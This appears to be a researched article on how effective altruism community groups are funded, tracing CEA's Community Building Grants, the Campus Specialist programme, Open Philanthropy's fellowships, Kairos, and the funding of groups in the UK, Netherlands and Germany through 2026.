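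Donations to each fund would remain restricted to that fund's grants. The EAIF would not pay CEA's operating costs, but its grants might overlap with CBG's. CEA had not yet decided who would be responsible for funding groups, and it did not rule out using some of its operating money for the EAIF's grants to those groups.

Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that the merger might make it harder for projects that competed with CEA to get funding, and that they might not be able to remove all bias towards CEA from the fund managers' decisions. They judged that stability and a common strategy were worth these risks. For local groups, the merger revived the 2019 concern about having a single funder, since CEA now housed both CBG and the main alternative to it.

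The move also showed that the two funders already had much in common. The Centre for Effective Altruism told groups it could not pay out funding from 1 June to 31 July 2025, though it would still review applications. EA Funds stopped payments for the same two months and would not process applications that arrived after 9 May until August, so groups could not get quick money from the EAIF while CEA's payments were on hold. CEA expected the pause to most affect university groups whose terms began around then, in countries such as Australia, India and Brazil.

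### The transfer of CBG's evaluation, 2026

In March 2026 Naomi N announced that EA Funds would take over evaluating CBG grants later that year. CEA wanted to put more of its staff time into programmes that it could expand easily. It had been able to expand EAGx, a series of locally organised conferences, because organisers in different places could follow the same model. CEA tried to write a similar guide for CBG but found that the best groups worked in different ways and that a group's success depended heavily on its leader.

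CEA also concluded that most of CBG's impact came from the grants themselves, so it kept the funding and ended or handed over most of the other support. Grantees took over their coordination calls and online discussion space, and CEA stopped its regular check-ins. An independent event is to replace the annual retreat.

The money that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives for CBG will stay separate from the EAIF's money and will not count towards the EAIF's fundraising. This protects EAIF donors from unknowingly paying for CBG. But CEA expects the EAIF's next leader to manage both budgets, so a group that loses its CBG grant and applies to the EAIF may find the same person in charge.

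New applicants cannot choose between CBG and the EAIF, because CBG was already accepting only renewals in 2025 and remains closed to new groups. Other city and national groups can ask the EAIF for funding, or apply to CEA's Group Support Grants for expenses.

In 2026 CBG is funding national groups in Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, city groups in New York and Washington DC, and AI Safety India. Nine of these 11 groups are in places on the 2021 list. India was not on that list, but at the time it was the only country CEA felt confident was a priority for new growth. AI Safety India is the only grantee named after a single cause.

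CEA conceded that the change had costs. Some grantees had wanted more guidance, and without it groups might find it harder to recruit and keep good organisers. Grantees would have fewer chances to learn from each other. They would also know less about how their funder makes decisions, so good ideas might go unfunded and refusals might surprise groups, as some already had.

The first of these drawbacks fits poorly with CEA's own reasoning, because if a group's success depends mainly on its leader, support that helps keep good leaders may be worth more than it appears. One commenter suspected that CEA had undervalued encouragement and accountability because they are hard to measure. CEA published no figures to support its view that the grants produced most of the impact, so it is hard to judge how much the groups will lose.

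CEA completed or nearly completed its 2026 evaluations before the announcement, which should protect current grantees from delays. In April, EA Funds advertised for a head of the EAIF who would also oversee a "streamlined" CBG with its own funding sources. EA Funds argued that the EAIF was valuable partly because it funded work that CEA would not prioritise, and that one leader could take a more integrated view of community building. Those aims could conflict when a local group wants to do something CEA considers unimportant.

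EA Funds extended the deadline for the post from 22 April to 3 May. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* later listed it with a deadline of 11 August, so the first search probably did not fill it. In an overview of CBG, the Centre for Effective Altruism says the transfer began in 2026 but does not say that it is complete.

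## Who pays for university groups and other local groups

CEA and two other organisations once supported local groups. The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), a project of Rethink Charity, helped people start and run groups around the world. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) worked with groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. According to *Local Group Support Overview*, LEAN offered free websites, email addresses and advice, while EAF offered German-language materials, speakers and one or two organiser meetings a year. Only CEA listed funding for groups among its services.

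EAF withdrew first. *Our plans for 2019* (Torges and Vollmer, 2018) announced that EAF would pass most of its community building to CEA, LEAN and local groups so that it could concentrate on preventing advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. LEAN then stopped supporting groups directly too, and by July 2019, according to Glass, both had moved to other priorities. CEA took over LEAN's newsletter for organisers, its day-to-day advice and the moderation of two online discussion groups. It also offered LEAN $50,000 towards its new work on surveys and technology.

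LEAN said in *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019* that it had long wanted CEA to invest more in groups and saw no need to duplicate the work, as long as its partners kept expanding personal support for groups "of all sizes and in all locations". CEA later met that condition only in part, since it kept basic advice open to everyone but limited CBG to certain places. In Germany, organisers founded a national network about a year after EAF withdrew, and NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* presents it as filling the gap.

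Groups lost little money through these withdrawals, because LEAN had mainly paid for things such as web domains and Meetup subscriptions. But organisers now relied on CEA for advice as well as funding.

### The Campus Specialist programme, 2021–2022

University organisers faced several changes of funder after 2021. The table shows where a new applicant from an effective altruism group could generally apply.

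| Period | Organisers' pay | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 to April 2022 | CEA at 17 universities, the EAIF elsewhere | CEA, the EAIF |
| April to August 2022 | Open Philanthropy, the EAIF | Open Philanthropy, the EAIF, CEA |
| August 2022 to December 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, CEA |
| From January 2025 | CEA, for full-time organisers only and by individual enquiry | CEA |

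In December 2021 CEA replaced the university part of CBG with the Campus Specialist programme, which made full-time organisers CEA employees. In *A huge opportunity for impact*, CEA apologised for several faults in CBG. CEA had made grants for only a year at a time, and some organisers had feared losing their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of unclear standards. It had also lacked a clear strategy for university groups and had given organisers too little support.

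Campus Specialists were to be employed for at least two years and could spend 30% of their time on other projects. Someone with no work experience would start on $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain. The default CBG grant in 2018 included only $35,000 for living costs. Students could work part-time as paid interns. CEA wanted at least a dozen universities to have a "Campus Centre" with an office and a full-time team by 2024.

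CEA justified this spending with a rough calculation, which assumed that a very good specialist might help ten people a year into high-impact careers. If each of them created an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years, and CEA discounted future value by 20% a year, the ten careers would be worth about $80 million today. CEA acknowledged that some of these people would have found such careers anyway, which could reduce the figure several-fold. The $2 million is the weakest part of the calculation because it is based on 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of what people in the most impactful roles achieve. Almost any salary is small compared with $80 million, so the calculation was little help in deciding how much to pay.

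CEA had better evidence for concentrating on a few universities. Open Philanthropy had surveyed 217 people whose careers it considered especially promising for the long-term future. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact that the analysis attributed to groups of any kind. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the respondents, and the results relied on their own judgments of what had influenced them.

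### Why CEA closed it

On 13 April 2022, four months after advertising the programme, CEA closed it and sent organisers to two new Open Philanthropy fellowships. The head of the Groups team wrote that the team had tried to serve three kinds of group with different needs, which were established groups at top universities, new university groups, and city and national groups. Hiring had taken much of the time that the head should have spent at the universities. Requests for basic help from the top universities had more than tripled in a year, which left little time for experiments. Organisers had asked for more management, but weekly remote calls with a manager were less useful than CEA had hoped.

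The team was doing better in other areas. New university groups rated its mentoring programme 9.1 out of 10. Among CBG grantees, the net promoter score (the percentage who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not) had risen from +28 to +65.

CEA also thought that Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund the top university groups, because it had experience helping people start organisations and encouraging them to be ambitious. Finally, CEA worried that by trying to cover every kind of group it had seemed to "own" the field. It saw some evidence that this had discouraged others from experimenting at top universities that year, but did not describe it. Critics had warned in 2019 about CEA being the only funder.

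In January 2022 CEA surveyed full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated 13 kinds of support from CEA and 8 from other people, including grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and the EAIF. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and other people's averaged 5.1. The gap was smaller in a separate survey of organisers of earlier-stage groups, where CEA's support averaged 4.8 and other people's 5.4.

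CEA pointed out several weaknesses in the first survey. CEA had divided its work into finer categories, which may have lowered the score for each. Some of its retreats were meant for less involved organisers. A service with a low average could also be very useful to a few organisers and easy for the rest to ignore. The survey was also very small. CEA's scores totalled 246 points at an average of 4.2, which means about 59 ratings, or four to five for each kind of support.

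Organisers found calls with CEA's staff less useful than calls with other people, but rated various forms of funding as quite useful. Even taken at face value, these results are a better reason for CEA to leave advice to others than to stop providing funding. The new fellowships provided money without mentoring.

### Open Philanthropy's two fellowships

The University Organizer Fellowship paid part-time and full-time organisers and covered their groups' expenses. The Century Fellowship gave a small number of people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to work on improving the long-term future. Open Philanthropy intended it partly for the strongest Campus Specialist applicants, and Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship* mentions a possible two-year renewal.

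In August 2022 two Open Philanthropy staff, Bergal and Zabel, explained how the first fellowship differed from CEA's programme. The fellowship was open to groups at any university in any country, and to groups on AI safety, forecasting or rationality as well as effective altruism. Zabel thought many people might want to reduce the risk of human extinction without first accepting effective altruism's philosophical arguments. The money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for the long-term future, but groups that focused on present-day problems could still apply. Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly.

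Zabel argued that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour, for example, would be cost-effective if it made a university five percentage points more likely to have a very strong group instead of an average one. She was not sure it would, but called higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. She also worried that it might attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals, or look frivolous to outsiders.

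Open Philanthropy said it had recommended about $5.9 million for the University Organizer Fellowship between 2022 and April 2024. That is roughly $2.9 million a year over two years, more than twice what CBG cost in 2020, although the fellowship covered more universities and topics.

### The EAIF withdraws

In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting applications from university groups that were eligible for the University Organizer Fellowship. The fund had been short of staff for months and was looking for areas that other funders already covered well. Its managers also thought that student organisers had a large effect on the community's culture, so choosing whom to fund needed more strategic thought than they could give it. The fund still accepted applications for projects that involved several universities and from organisations that supported student groups.

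The EAIF expected little change for applicants, but noted that Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68% of them, compared with just under 85% of the university groups that had applied to the EAIF. This does not prove that Open Philanthropy was stricter, because the two funders may have had different applicants. The EAIF's managers thought a higher bar would probably be right, but acknowledged that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy's judgement.

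They also saw a drawback in having one funder make more of the decisions, because its mistakes would be more likely to affect many groups in the same way. CEA had withdrawn in April partly to make room for other funders, but four months later most student organisers who wanted to be paid could apply only to Open Philanthropy.

### Back to CEA, and on to Kairos

Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications from university effective altruism groups after 31 December 2024 and handed responsibility for supporting them back to CEA. It wanted to run fewer small-grant programmes, and it thought CEA could do the work better because CEA already mentored organisers and met them at retreats.

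CEA took over only part of what the fellowship had paid for. It took on the two existing full-time organisers that summer and expected to make more Group Support Grants for expenses (CEA 2024). These grants were less flexible than Open Philanthropy's money because CEA set amounts for particular items. Pay for part-time organisers ended. Open Philanthropy had found that paying undergraduates was unusual among student societies and might put off the people a group hoped to attract. CEA thought such pay could be valuable but lacked the capacity to set up a system for it, and planned to study the question in 2025.

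One organiser replied that an Open Philanthropy grant had been the most important factor in allowing her to start her group, and feared that only well-off students would be able to run one. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. A third suspected that few applicants had asked for money because they needed it. CEA agreed that some organisers probably could not manage without pay but did not know how many.

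CEA's funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, so the hand-over changed who chose the groups more than where the money came from. With the hand-over, CEA also resumed work it had given up in 2022. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* listed the Campus Specialist programme among the earlier efforts whose lessons CEA was using.

In summer 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains and supports people entering the field. Open Philanthropy thought organisers did better with more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give. Kairos already ran a mentoring programme for these groups and says the programme began in CEA's Groups team.

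The replacement, Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, combines mentoring with funding. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos promised funding at levels similar to Open Philanthropy's and offered separate grants to experienced organisers who did not need a mentor. Groups without a legal entity would pay their expenses with a card that had a spending limit. University groups could again get funding and advice from the same organisation. In 2026, by contrast, CEA kept the CBG grants but dropped most of the support that came with them.

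### Where funded city and national groups get their money

Effective Altruism UK, formerly EA London, raised all its money for community building from local donors until the end of 2018. Effective Altruism UK (2025) reports that CEA has funded this work since January 2019. For the year to March 2025, the Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE ALTRUISM UK* lists income of £136,491 and spending of £77,081. Part of the difference is probably money CEA paid in advance, since the trustees note that a significant part of the charity's reserves was for later periods. The income also includes donations that the charity passes on to other projects.

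In their review of 2025, Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, give more detail about what each source paid for:

| Cost | Amount | Source of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, including €135,000 for staff | about €197,000 | mainly CBG, with smaller contributions from elsewhere |
| EAGxAmsterdam conference | about €181,000 | a separate CEA events grant |
| Group's share of its Amsterdam office (included in operations) | €6,000 | the group's own budget |
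| Other half of the office's cost | about €6,000 | the EAIF and fees from co-tenants |

The review does not give the exact amount of the €197,000 that came from CBG. It lists CBG, CEA's conference funding and the EAIF as the group's main sources, all of which have been part of CEA since the 2025 merger. The group planned to start looking in 2026 for other donors and ways to earn money.

EA Germany had more varied sources of income at the end of 2024. Besides CBG and a CEA conference grant, it received private donations, fees from projects it helped to run, and money from Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing programme, paid through the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. Even so, a cut by CEA could have left a gap of up to €74,000 in 2025, about a fifth of the group's core spending of €360,000 in 2024. The group had no reserves to keep operating if CEA did not renew its grant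 from March.

### Options for groups outside CBG in 2026

A city or national group without a CBG grant can apply to the EAIF for larger sums, including for salaries. Besceli lists a past grant of $93,000 towards the pay of Effective Altruism Australia's first chief executive. At the end of 2025 he estimated that the fund would have to raise $1.9 million to make as many grants in 2026 as in 2025. The new director of EA Funds has since acknowledged that some applicants waited too long for decisions.

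Groups can apply for CEA's Group Support Grants to cover running costs, mostly snacks, books and room hire. The grants can also help with retreats, at $150 a person. CEA (2025) resumed payments in August 2025 after a two-month pause and encouraged all groups without other funding to consider applying, because it thought too few had done so. Groups with a Community Building Grant and groups in Russia, Iran or mainland China are not eligible. An organiser has an interview with CEA and then submits a budget, and CEA pays after a background check and a signed agreement. CEA ended a separate scheme for rapid grants after finding that it saved very little time.
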